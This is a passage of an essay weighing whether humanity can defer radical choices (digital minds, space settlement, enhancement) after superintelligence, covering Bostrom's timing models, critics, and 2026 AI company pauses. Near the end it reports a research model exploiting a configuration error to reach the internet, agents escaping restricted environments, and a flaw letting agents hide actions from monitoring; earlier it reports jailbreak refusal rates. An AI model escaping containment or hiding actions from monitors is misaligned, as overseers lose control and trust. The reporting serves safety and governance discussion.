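As with Binder's model, the 20% can also stand for the risk that a postponed choice goes permanently wrong in a society that already uses superintelligence for medicine. With mortality at 0.07% a year, people who expect the radical change to double their quality of life should wait 39 years for that risk to fall if they don't discount the future, and about five years if they discount it at 3%. People now alive therefore have some reason to want the reflection to end within a lifetime, but hardly any reason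 to want it to end within a year.

### Did anybody ask the patients?

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step, though he doesn't ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban. He also thinks the models should measure what people want instead of their well-being. If an ordinary person were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000, he expects they would be baffled rather than answer 20% or even 1%. He offers no survey, but it is hard to believe that most people would choose the 97% gamble.

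Other readers used the surgery comparison against Bostrom, since a patient decides whether to have an operation, while here a few developers or officials would decide for everyone. He replied that working out the trade-offs can help whoever has to choose without settling who that should be, and that the real decision will probably come out of a far from ideal process anyway. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer Häggström's demand, because an operation can be in a patient's interest and still be wrong to perform without asking them.

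Critics also pointed out that existing people care about more than their own lifespans. Many want their children to flourish, want humanity to continue, or want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom thinks the effects of concern for family roughly cancel, because a grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake and they might accept an earlier one for hers. But no opposing wish offsets the wish for humanity to continue. Bostrom agreed that people have this wish and said it belonged in an analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he had put off.

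Bostrom then appealed to how societies behave, arguing that governments spend far more on present citizens than on future ones and often leave future citizens with large debts. One critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction, and that hardly any politician would be untroubled if everyone became infertile but lived out their lives happily. The critic seems right about this, since few people appear to hold a person-affecting view as strict as the one in these models.

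A stronger objection is that the simplest model ignores how deaths are distributed. It treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equal to a launch that certainly kills 97% of people and gives the survivors their 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call the second option monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even a little about future generations should find the first one worse, because the second leaves survivors who can have children. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises and was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also said that killing people selected by lottery may differ morally from allowing a technology to advance, and that the lottery would leave survivors and victims with extremely unequal lives. These replies weaken the comparison, but in making them he also concedes that expected lifespan is a poor guide to what people may do to each other.

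Häggström is angriest about how the paper might influence people. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, in which an author invites readers to draw a bold conclusion (here, that humanity should hurry) and retreats under criticism to a modest one (that hurrying follows from a particular moral view). Bostrom admitted that people might well quote him in this way, but his paper states that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and it lists many ways a pause could backfire. He has since said that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but treats it as one voice in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which moral theories have seats and must compromise.

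Some readers thought Bostrom had conceded too much to other views. One wrote that he would go further and usually put the billions now alive ahead of speculation about what may happen in millions of years. He argued that any theory that gives full weight to every possible future person makes everyone now alive count for almost nothing. He compared a government that blocks medical progress by regulating AI to a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating, since both harm the sick. Another reader replied that the disease does the harm, and that failing to provide a cure nobody has discovered yet is different from causing a death. The first reader acknowledged that his case depends on the risk from AI being low.

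Another critic accepted the focus on existing people but objected that the paper analyzes safety progress in great detail without ever estimating how likely medicine is to achieve long lives without superintelligence. If there is a fair chance of that within 30 years, many people now alive could get most of the benefit without risking superintelligence, and the comparison with a fatal disease is much weaker. Bostrom agreed that better medicine would justify a later launch, but he did not estimate how likely it was. He said that longevity research had progressed slowly so far but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he took as a further reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

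### What the models leave out

Bostrom deliberately excludes future generations and what he calls "arcane" matters, including digital minds with moral status, aliens and the possibility that we live in a simulation. But digital minds could matter even on a person-affecting view. If AI systems that do medical research have interests, and people will build them in any case, then what happens to those systems during a delay also counts. A society could save human lives by making millions of such minds work in misery, and Bostrom's models would leave out their suffering.

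The models also include no outcome worse than death. Several readers worried about a launch that works as its owners intend and leaves most people permanently at the owners' mercy. If lives last 1,400 years, people now alive would endure such an outcome for centuries. If it is as bad to live through as a good outcome is good, each percentage point of risk of it lowers expected value twice as much as a percentage point of risk of death. The prospect of a very long life is the strongest reason for people now alive to want superintelligence soon, but it also gives them a personal stake in avoiding a bad lock-in.

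## Can the benefits be released while the radical choices wait?

Deferring the radical changes makes sense only if people can have the cures without them, and this could fail in two ways. The AI that finds the cures may also supply the means of radical change, and some of the postponed choices may be settled by default while people wait.

### Tools instead of artificial scientists

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, believes that people can get almost everything they want from AI without building anything that could replace them. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he rates AI systems on autonomy, generality and capability. He uses the term "tool AI" for systems that are strong in only one of these, such as a bidding bot in an online auction (autonomy), a small language model (generality) or AlphaGo,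 which beat the world's best Go players (capability). He would also allow systems that are strong in two, with much more effort to manage them. He argues that nobody should build a system that is strong in all three until its makers can guarantee that it is safe.

Aguirre uses "guarantee" to mean a number, such as the expected time between failures, and a reason to believe it. One way to provide such a guarantee is to prove mathematically that a program has some property, for example that a person can always switch it off. Programmers can currently do this only for fairly short programs and simple properties, and Aguirre admits that extending it to AI is very ambitious. He also suggests building larger systems from limited parts whose work people can check.

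This plan is partly a pause, since it delays the most powerful AI systems as well as the radical outcomes. Aguirre accepts that cures for all diseases would take longer and that this is a real drawback, but he argues that people can build the stronger systems later and almost everyone will still benefit. Whether almost everyone would benefit depends on how long the delay lasts. At today's death rate, about one in thirteen of the people now alive would die during a ten-year wait.

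### How much medicine, and from what kind of machine?

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, forecasts what would follow if powerful AI arrived and all went well. He thinks it would bring the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. That would include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, cutting cancer deaths by 95% or more, preventing Alzheimer's disease, curing most mental illness and doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years.

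Amodei says he had no rigorous method for compiling this list, but he does give an argument for the speed. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way of measuring or altering living things. One example is the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune mechanism it uses, but took another 25 years to realize they could edit genes with it. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries. Amodei infers that talent is scarce and that a large supply of it could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent.

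Amodei doesn't expect a hundredfold increase, because cells and animals grow at their own speed and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Trials on patients are also slow, and he thinks this is largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Regulators can approve a treatment quickly when it works very well, as they did with the COVID-19 vaccines in nine months. Drugs against ageing are harder to test because ageing takes decades, so researchers would need reliable early signs that a treatment was working.

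Most of this is familiar in the sense that matters for deferral. Amodei leaves out mind uploading, or copying a human brain into software, because he expects it to take more than ten years even with powerful AI. If he is right, most of the medicine would arrive before one of the most radical changes, and people would have some time to think about that change. But he also expects people to gain full control over their weight, appearance and reproduction, to improve all their mental abilities, and to have moments of inspiration or transcendence far more often. Somewhere in that list, medicine becomes the posthuman change that deferral would postpone, and no new technology separates the two. A gene-editing method that cures an inherited disease could also help parents choose a child's temperament.

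The forecast also depends on the kind of machine that Aguirre would forbid. Amodei has in mind a "virtual biologist" rather than a tool for analysing data. It would design and direct experiments, invent new methods and work by itself for days or weeks. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and millions of copies could run at once. So nobody can promise the cures Amodei forecasts if such machines are forbidden. Narrow tools have already achieved a lot. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won its creators a Nobel Prize. But it is unknown how much of Amodei's list such tools could deliver, and the less they can deliver, the more people will die while the stronger machines are delayed.

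### A century of everything at once

Anyone who builds a virtual biologist with these abilities has also built a virtual physicist, engineer and programmer. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the number of AI systems companies can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because the computing power for running them grows 2.5-fold and their efficiency improves tenfold. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI does a tiny share of the world's research. But if AI systems come to contribute as much as all human scientists, total research effort will have roughly doubled over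 the previous year, and it will rise thirteenfold in the next if the trend continues.

Results would not rise in proportion. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and slower progress where experiments take a long time, as in drug development.

The radical technology could be ready before the familiar benefit, which could make deferral difficult. A cure has to pass trials in human bodies, whereas a new kind of digital mind may need only better software and enough computing power. The virtual biologists might also be digital minds with interests of their own, in which case society would have created a large population of such minds to get the cures. Amodei's ten years of breathing space apply to uploaded humans, not to these systems.

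Space settlement is easier to separate from medicine, because it takes mines, factories and rockets, which are slow to build and hard to hide. The robots and cheap energy that could end poverty on Earth would also make it easier to mine asteroids, but people don't need asteroids to end poverty. Growth on one planet does have a limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if fusion plants produced half as much power as sunlight brings to Earth, their heat would warm the planet by tens of degrees. But that much power is several thousand times what people use today, so a society could become extremely rich before it had to move industry off Earth. People can still decide what to build, even though they probably can't speed up science enough for Amodei's cures without also learning how to do more radical things.

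### What OpenAI held back

Developers already release some of what a system can do and withhold the rest. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in the company's safety rules. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this means that with the right tools Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems, and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

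OpenAI released the model two days later. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the public version reviews code for security and repairs flaws, but it will not write an exploit, a working attack that proves a flaw is real. OpenAI reserved the stronger functions for a small group of testers.

The line between the two versions is imperfect. When OpenAI tested Astra with requests meant to bypass its restrictions, the model refused 91.5% of them. The company therefore added filters outside the model, and warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. The line also changes over time. Nine weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for the kind of work it had withheld. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that this model wrote working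 exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. It also completed 95% of a set of attack tasks, all of which Astra had refused, even in its version for approved security workers. Selected customers can use GPT-6 Cyber, and OpenAI is widening access.

The episode suggests that a company can sell most of what a model does while keeping a dangerous function from most customers, at least for a time. Deferral would need more, because it has to prevent outcomes, and OpenAI only restricted a function. A filter can recognise a request to attack a browser, but people could work towards settling the galaxy through ordinary requests, such as one engineer asking for a lighter rocket engine and another for a robot that can repair other robots. Similarly, a company that only wants a more lifelike companion for lonely customers might create something that can suffer. OpenAI's limits on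 its customers also don't stop the company from using the full model itself, or a rival from selling one without limits.

### Which problems can people leave to a later superintelligence?

If people can't keep the technologies apart, they might still postpone the hard choices until superintelligence can help with them. On this view, preparing for anything except control of the AI is wasted effort, because a superintelligence that turned against people would make all other plans irrelevant, and one on their side could solve whatever problems remained.

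MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can wait for AI's help. A chemist who searches for new drugs by hand today adds little if AI will soon search far faster. They also expect technology for reshaping human preferences to arrive late, and see limited value in preparing for it now. But in other cases, by the time AI can help, it will be too late to use that help.

Some problems may arise before superintelligence does. A group inside a government or an AI company could seize power using AI that is useful but well short of superintelligence. Nobody could later ask a superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the group would control it.

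Some opportunities to solve a problem also disappear before the problem becomes urgent. Machine-learning researchers can influence AI companies today by refusing to work for reckless ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that researchers organise for this purpose soon, since they will lose most of their bargaining power once AI can do their jobs.

Early rules tend to last, even when the people who wrote them had smaller matters in mind. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, which may affect how large a drone army any country builds later.

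Negotiation takes years as well, and superintelligence might not speed it up much. In *How to Make the Future Better*, another essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members started with interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones five years later, and brought those into force four years after that. If technology advanced ten times as fast as usual, those last four years would bring 40 years' worth of change. At the same pace, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought a 24-hour deadline would have led to a far riskier course.

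A fair division of power is easiest to agree on while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two countries are racing to build superintelligence, the leader has an 80% chance of winning, and the winner gets everything. They could instead sign a binding deal to split the result 80–20. If extra resources matter less to a country the more it has, so that value grows with the square root of resources, the deal is worth 89% of the whole prize to the leader and 45% to the laggard. Without it, their chances are worth only 80% and 20%. Both should sign before the race ends, because afterwards the winner already has everything and has no selfish reason to share.

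The deal offers no such gain to anyone who values twice the resources twice as much, as a person who wants to fill galaxies with happy lives might. National leaders mostly care about security, prosperity and keeping their positions, so many of them should find the deal attractive, though less so the more they want to settle the universe.

Deferral itself has to start early for the same reasons. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, at least for a time, so that society can use superintelligence to think about how to govern settlement. Governments would have to negotiate it before anyone was able to launch a probe.

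### Digital minds can arrive without a decision

A large population of digital minds could build up as companies sell more AI systems, without anyone deciding to create one. At MacAskill and Moorhouse's rate of growth, there would be more than 15,000 systems within three years for each one in use today. Scientists don't know what makes a system conscious, so companies could create huge numbers of minds without knowing or agreeing whether any of them can feel.

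Customers won't be able to tell whether AI systems have feelings by talking to them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect two commercial pressures on how the systems behave. People will pay for assistants, companions and imitations of dead relatives that seem to have feelings, whether or not they do. Owners will also profit from systems that deny having feelings and say they enjoy serving, whatever the truth. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to factory farming, where breeders have selected chickens to grow as fast as possible and the chickens have no say.

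Waiting to decide what people owe digital minds means treating them as property in the meantime. By default, people own AI systems as they own any other software, and a digital mind would have no legal protection. MacAskill fears that this arrangement could last because those who benefit from it will not want to give it up.

In a 2021 paper on artificial suffering, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He worried that people could multiply suffering on a vast scale before they understood what they had made. This is the closest proposal to a true deferral of digital minds, but the word "knowingly" limits it, because a company that sincerely believes its systems feel nothing could go on as before. If lawmakers instead banned every system that might be conscious,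 they could end up banning the virtual biologists too, which are the fastest route to the cures.

Forethought's 2025 proposals would regulate digital minds rather than forbid them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest minimum design standards, under which a mind that can feel should be able to state its interests freely and accurately, refuse a task for good reasons and say that it wants to leave its situation. They would consider banning some designs, such as simulations of living people made without their consent. They also see a case for rights to own property, make contracts and sue. They consider a right not to be restarted, since a digital mind that has chosen to end can be brought back from a saved copy.

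MacAskill wants other AI companies to follow Anthropic in hiring staff to work on AI welfare, and wants public discussion of economic and political rights for AI systems to begin now. But both essays warn against granting too much too soon. Rights that give AI systems money and influence could make it easier for them to take control, especially if every copy had a vote.

These proposals differ in how easily people could reverse them. Suppose a government requires companies to treat certain systems as if they could suffer, and scientists later show that the systems can't. The companies have wasted some money, and the government can repeal the rule. Voting rights would be much harder to withdraw, because the new voters would have a say in the repeal. Protection from suffering is therefore much better suited to a period of deferral than political equality is. Limits on how many possibly conscious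 systems companies may run would also be suitable, though they would slow research.

MacAskill favours laws that expire after perhaps 20 years unless legislators renew them, for questions like these that he thinks nobody is yet wise enough to answer. He quotes Thomas Jefferson, who believed that every law should lapse after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. An expiry date also gives people who lose the first argument a reason to accept the result for now. That seems to have worked for Intelsat, whose temporary first agreements helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

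### Who gets the Solar System?

A country that leaves space alone loses its options there if another country claims it. MacAskill thinks the likely rule is "seizers keepers", in which whoever takes a resource first holds it indefinitely. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. A country or company that captured much of that energy could outgrow everyone else without attacking anybody.

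MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Russia as a precedent. It increased its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better weapons, and it still owes much of its power to that land. They also think a star system would be easier to defend than to attack. If so, whoever settled one first could keep it, and the first division of the stars might be permanent.

Existing law does little to prevent this. The main agreement is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, and MacAskill says it is unclear which private uses of space resources would violate it. The United States takes a permissive view of private extraction.

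MacAskill suggests that governments could ban the ownership or use of certain space resources, require international approval before anyone claims them, or begin with non-binding agreements and shared norms. These limits could apply to the number of objects in orbit, to the use of resources elsewhere in the Solar System, or only to what lies beyond it. He proposes that any new space law include a clause allowing travel outside the Solar System only with international agreement, or only for verified scientific missions. Few people care about such journeys yet, so he thinks the clause might meet little resistance.

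The restrictions could be temporary, or could take effect only when some condition is met. MacAskill gives two possible triggers, the start of an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly speeds up research, including AI research) and the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. A conditional rule places very little burden on anyone today, and people who doubt the condition will ever be met have little reason to oppose it.

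Both triggers have weaknesses. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest dating the start of an intelligence explosion from when AI has automated half the work of machine-learning researchers. But AI companies are best placed to know when that has happened, and they may not want to announce it. The size of the space economy is easier to observe, but the 1% threshold could come late. If the space economy doubled every year relative to Earth's, it would grow from 1% to equal size in less than seven years. If it doubled every six months, this would take less than three and a half years, which is shorter than the four years Intelsat's members needed to put their permanent agreements in place. Such a trigger is useful only if governments have already written the rules it activates.

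An expiry date is also riskier for a ban on interstellar probes than for a law on AI welfare. If the ban lapses because governments can't agree to renew it, a single launch could have permanent effects. It would be safer for the ban to continue until governments vote to change it, and waiting would do little harm, since a delay of decades puts so few distant galaxies out of reach. But a few governments could then block settlement for ever, so the rule would need a way to overcome a veto.

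MacAskill himself thinks the world probably won't delay the rush for space resources. Leaders may, in his view, have only a few years between realising that large-scale settlement is coming and seeing it begin. He therefore also wants work on how to divide the resources if the rush isn't delayed, including what share to leave for future generations or digital minds.

### Where restraint is enough

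Restraint is enough to postpone a choice that stays open when everybody leaves it alone, but not one that a single group can make for all the others or that is made gradually through ordinary business.

| Choice | What happens if people make no rules | What keeps the choice open |
|---|---|---|
| Mind uploading, deep changes to human motives | Nothing, until the technology exists | Restraint for now |
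| Sending probes to other stars | The first group able to launch decides | An agreement before anyone can launch |
| Using resources in the Solar System | Whoever arrives first keeps them | Limits written in advance, with a trigger |
| Creating digital minds | Companies create them and own them | Minimum standards soon, with an expiry date |
| Dividing power after superintelligence | The winner decides | A deal while nobody knows who will win |

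Even the first row may change. If people with altered minds did better at work or in war, others would feel pressure to follow, and the choice would need rules too. Ordinary medicine could bring this about sooner, since a drug for people with failing memories might also sharpen healthy people's memories.

Rules made in advance also favor some outcomes over others. A temporary law that treats AI systems as property would make their owners richer and give them the motive and the means to keep the law in place. Supporters of deferral therefore have to take a position on digital minds and space while they still know little about either. At best, they can choose rules that later generations could easily change, whichever way those generations decide.

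## Could a deferral be kept without freezing society?

A deferral that lasts for decades has to bind people who never agreed to it, including rivals who would gain by breaking it and grandchildren who may see no point in it. In a 2021 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson gave his reasons for thinking that a long reflection would need something close to a world government. His argument has four steps:

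1. *Small choices add up.* People influence one another in what they do, expect and want, so their choices tend to move together. Within a few decades, the combined effect can be so broad and deep that reversing it would be enormously expensive, even if it were possible in principle.
2. *Stopping this takes a very strong authority.* To prevent nuclear war, asteroid strikes or pandemics, governments have to coordinate against a few exceptional dangers. To prevent every practically irreversible change for centuries, somebody would have to control far more of ordinary life. Hanson thinks such an arrangement would deserve the name "world government".
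3. *People would come to prefer it.* A society that allowed only the changes needed for philosophical debate would be very different from ours. Its members would get used to a static world, and many would see it as proper or even ideal.
4. *A few people could make it permanent.* If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could veto the end, and the reflection might continue for ever.

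Cars illustrate the first step. Millions of families bought cars for their own convenience, planners widened the roads, and shops moved to the edge of town, until life without a car became difficult in many places. No single purchase was irreversible, so a ban on irreversible acts would not have stopped any of them.

Hanson grants that people might be able to slow change in a few areas for a limited time, to think longer about especially important actions. The deferral strategy requires roughly this. His argument therefore threatens the strategy only if the deferral turns out to cover much of ordinary life or to last for centuries.

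### Do the biggest decisions have to come first?

Ord wanted humanity to make itself safe first and reflect afterwards. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, objects that people can't follow this order, because becoming safe already requires the kind of decision they were supposed to reflect on first. To remove the risk of nuclear war, for example, the world might need a global government or a power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Either would be a major political change that later generations might be unable to undo.

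He finds the same problem in the people who would do the reflecting. MacAskill has suggested that they might first enhance their intellects, but whether to enhance people is one of the main questions they would be considering. A reflection of 10,000 years would also ask about 500 generations to make sacrifices for distant descendants. People might be more willing if they lived long enough to see the end, but whether to extend life that far is another question for the reflection.

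Stocker also expects somebody to break the reflection early. If the first group to explore the galaxy gains a great deal, going early may be selfishly rational, even if everyone would do better by waiting. The more likely a breach seems, the less anyone expects to gain by waiting, so he concludes that everybody would know the reflection would never finish. Only authoritarian institutions could prevent this.

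Stocker's conclusion is too strong. Suppose two countries each get 100 if both keep the agreement to defer. A country that breaks it gets 60 whatever the other does, and a country that keeps it while the other breaks it gets nothing. Each should keep the agreement as long as it thinks the other is more than 60% likely to do so. If inspections raise that confidence to 90%, keeping the agreement is worth 90 and breaking it is worth 60. If rumours of cheating lower it to 50%, keeping the agreement is worth only 50, so both countries break it even though both wanted it to last. The conclusion follows only if breaking the agreement is worth more than 100, or if nobody can find out what the others are doing.

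The objection about order is harder to answer. A 30-year deferral doesn't require a world free of existential risk, and governments could begin with treaties they can leave. But a 10,000-year reflection makes sense only once background risk is very low, and Stocker is probably right that people would have to settle some large political questions to lower it that far.

His own best reply is that the reflection might be short, because a powerful enough computer could do all the thinking in a few days. But people would have to build the computer first, and they could make an irreversible mistake while building it.

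### How few rules would be enough?

Ord did not want world government in the sense of a single point of control, because he feared it could lead to worldwide totalitarianism or permanently lock in bad values. In a passage that Hanson quotes, Ord guessed that humanity could become safe with "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints" needed to stop people in one or two countries from putting everyone's future at risk. But he also wanted institutions with the latest information about risks and the power and will to act decisively. Even minimal rules could therefore require a strong authority to enforce them.

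Ord's period of reflection would also leave most of life alone and hold back only bold actions that might be irreversible, so the first step of Hanson's argument exaggerates what Ord asked for. But his argument may still apply to a short list of postponed choices, to an extent that depends on which choices are on it.

An interstellar launch is a single deliberate act. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun would power the launches, and the swarm would be very hard to hide. Inspectors could watch for such projects without supervising ordinary life, much as they watch for nuclear tests. However, a small probe to a nearby star would take far less equipment, so inspectors would have more to monitor as technology improved.

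Digital minds and human enhancement are more like cars, because both could spread through ordinary purchases. People could also give up control over society gradually. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that many people who oppose handing the future to AI also expect very strong pressure to do so. An office that lets an AI system make one more decision can reverse that choice at first, but after 20 years there may be nobody left who knows how to do the work. To prevent this, regulators would have to supervise ordinary business in every large economy, which is close to Hanson's second step.

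His third step is much weaker if only a short list of changes is deferred. A society that receives new medicines and cheaper energy every year keeps changing, so its members have little reason to grow attached to things staying the same. They could still grow attached to one particular ban and defend it out of habit long after the reasons for it had gone.

The veto, however, is a problem even for a list with one item. Ord suggested requiring a large supermajority for some choices, or delaying people's ability to make them. Suppose 20 governments vote on whether to end a deferral, and each has an independent 90% chance of being in favour. The motion would pass only 12% of the time if the vote had to be unanimous, but more than 99% of the time if two-thirds were enough. If each government were equally likely to vote either way, the motion would get two-thirds of the votes only about 6% of the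 time. Real governments influence one another, so the exact figures mean little, but a supermajority rule can protect a deferral while opinion is divided without letting one government block change for ever.

The length of the deferral matters at least as much as the voting rule. The table shows how likely a deferral is to last if the chance of somebody breaking it is the same every year.

| Chance of a breach each year | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 10,000 years |
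|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | practically never |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |

To have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, a deferral would need to keep the risk of a breach below about 1 in 14,000 a year. Only extremely tight enforcement could achieve that, so Hanson's inference that a long reflection would require a world government is convincing. A deferral of a few decades can survive much looser enforcement.

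### How a pause can do harm

Bostrom's 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence lists 14 ways in which a pause in AI development, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Most would also threaten a deferral, though some would be less serious.

Several of the risks of restricting AI development involve cheating or work moving elsewhere. Developers might go underground or move to less cooperative countries, leaving the field to less careful people. Governments might exempt national security, which would push AI work from civilians to the military. Bostrom expects this to bring more interest in destructive uses, less democratic oversight and a greater risk that somebody uses AI to seize power. Parties to an international agreement might run secret programmes, and accusations of cheating could start a conflict. Even a failed campaign for restrictions could make the race worse by drawing governments'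 attention to how much the technology matters. A national security exemption could also weaken a deferral, since a government that forbade companies to create digital minds might still create them for its army.

A deferral also becomes riskier the longer it lasts. If developers stop training stronger AI systems while chips and algorithms keep improving, progress could be explosive once the pause ends, and people would have had no practice with the systems in between. In the extreme case, the pause lasts until an ordinary home computer can run a dangerous model, and nobody can control its use. The deferral strategy lets AI advance, so fewer unused improvements in chips and algorithms would build up, but the means of taking the postponed steps would still accumulate. After 30 years of rapid progress in rockets and robots, a single company might be able to launch probes that had once required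 a superpower, and several could launch as soon as the rules lapsed.

Governments might build a strong control apparatus to enforce a pause, and Bostrom thinks this could make the future more totalitarian. The stockpile makes this more likely, because as the forbidden step becomes cheaper, more people can afford to take it and the authorities have to watch them too.

A pause could also become permanent without anyone choosing that. Bostrom compares this to a person who has resolved to swim but balks at the cold water. Steady impatience would explain the hesitation only if the swimmer discounted the future by about 50% a minute. Officials approaching a risky launch may likewise postpone it each time the date arrives. Repeated delay can also happen when nobody is inconsistent. If the people in charge are never very old or very sick, they have good personal reasons to wait a few decades, and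 by then their successors have the same reasons. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay. He worries more about a single dominant actor or an international body with wide discretion, although such a body is also the best protection against cheating.

Other items on the list are political. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. If people ignore the warnings and no disaster follows, those who gave them lose credibility. Poorly written rules could keep safety staff busy with paperwork while the real risks remain. Campaigning could radicalise some supporters and lead AI companies to unite against safety researchers. A pause might also cause a recession and make people see the world as a fight over limited resources. That last danger is smaller under deferral, because people would still receive the new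 medicines and cheap energy.

Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive. The developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions, and the pause ends when a competitor catches up, so it needs no regulator and is unlikely to become permanent. Moratoriums by one government or by international agreement can last longer but bring more of the dangers he lists. For a close race between the United States and China, he also suggests that both agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, possibly with inspectors to check that their biggest AI centres are idle.

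### What AI companies did in 2026

Nobody has yet tried to defer digital minds or interstellar settlement, but in 2026 leading AI companies held back some of their own work. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the situation to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. Siegler noted that AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. There were only plans, including a White House plan to vet the most advanced models before wide release and a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a body that would test models across the industry.

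In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company paused training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents look for other ways out. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

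Outsiders had limited means of checking OpenAI's security. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found weaknesses in its internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified this.

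On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a new model, from November to January. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the chance of disaster from AI is not fixed, because developers can change it by how they build AI. He wanted time to protect the new model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei said no specific security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training a new frontier model, it would not use the model to help make later ones more capable.

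Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait longer. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes a wait of 60 to 90 days that a government agency could extend, with narrow exceptions for safety work. He would also bar companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels without suitable safeguards.

OpenAI made a different proposal a few hours later. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its September pause had a "real competitive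 cost", and that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

This cap is closer to deferral than a pause is, because people could keep using AI up to the limit while they debated whether to raise it. But a cap set relative to human ability can also rise if people enhance their own abilities. Companies that wanted smarter machines would have a reason to promote human enhancement, which is one of the changes that deferral would postpone.

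OpenAI would help set the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model has to choose between at each point, so lower is better. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, describes it as a possible basis for coordinating a slowdown. According to UA.News, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that companies calculate it differently. Until they agree on a method, they can't use it to check whether everyone is keeping to the same limit.

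| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | its Mythos model | about four months, February to June |
| OpenAI | training of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October |
| Anthropic | pretraining of its next model | at least six weeks, November to January |
| Anthropic | use of each new frontier model in research on stronger ones | 14 days per model |

(The first row comes from an October post by Amodei, which the newsletter Tech Trenches cites.)

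### Do a few months of restraint make decades more likely?

The longest wait in the table was about four months, and a 30-year deferral would be about 90 times as long. Each company also chose to wait and could stop waiting at any time, so these pauses were the kind that end when a competitor catches up.

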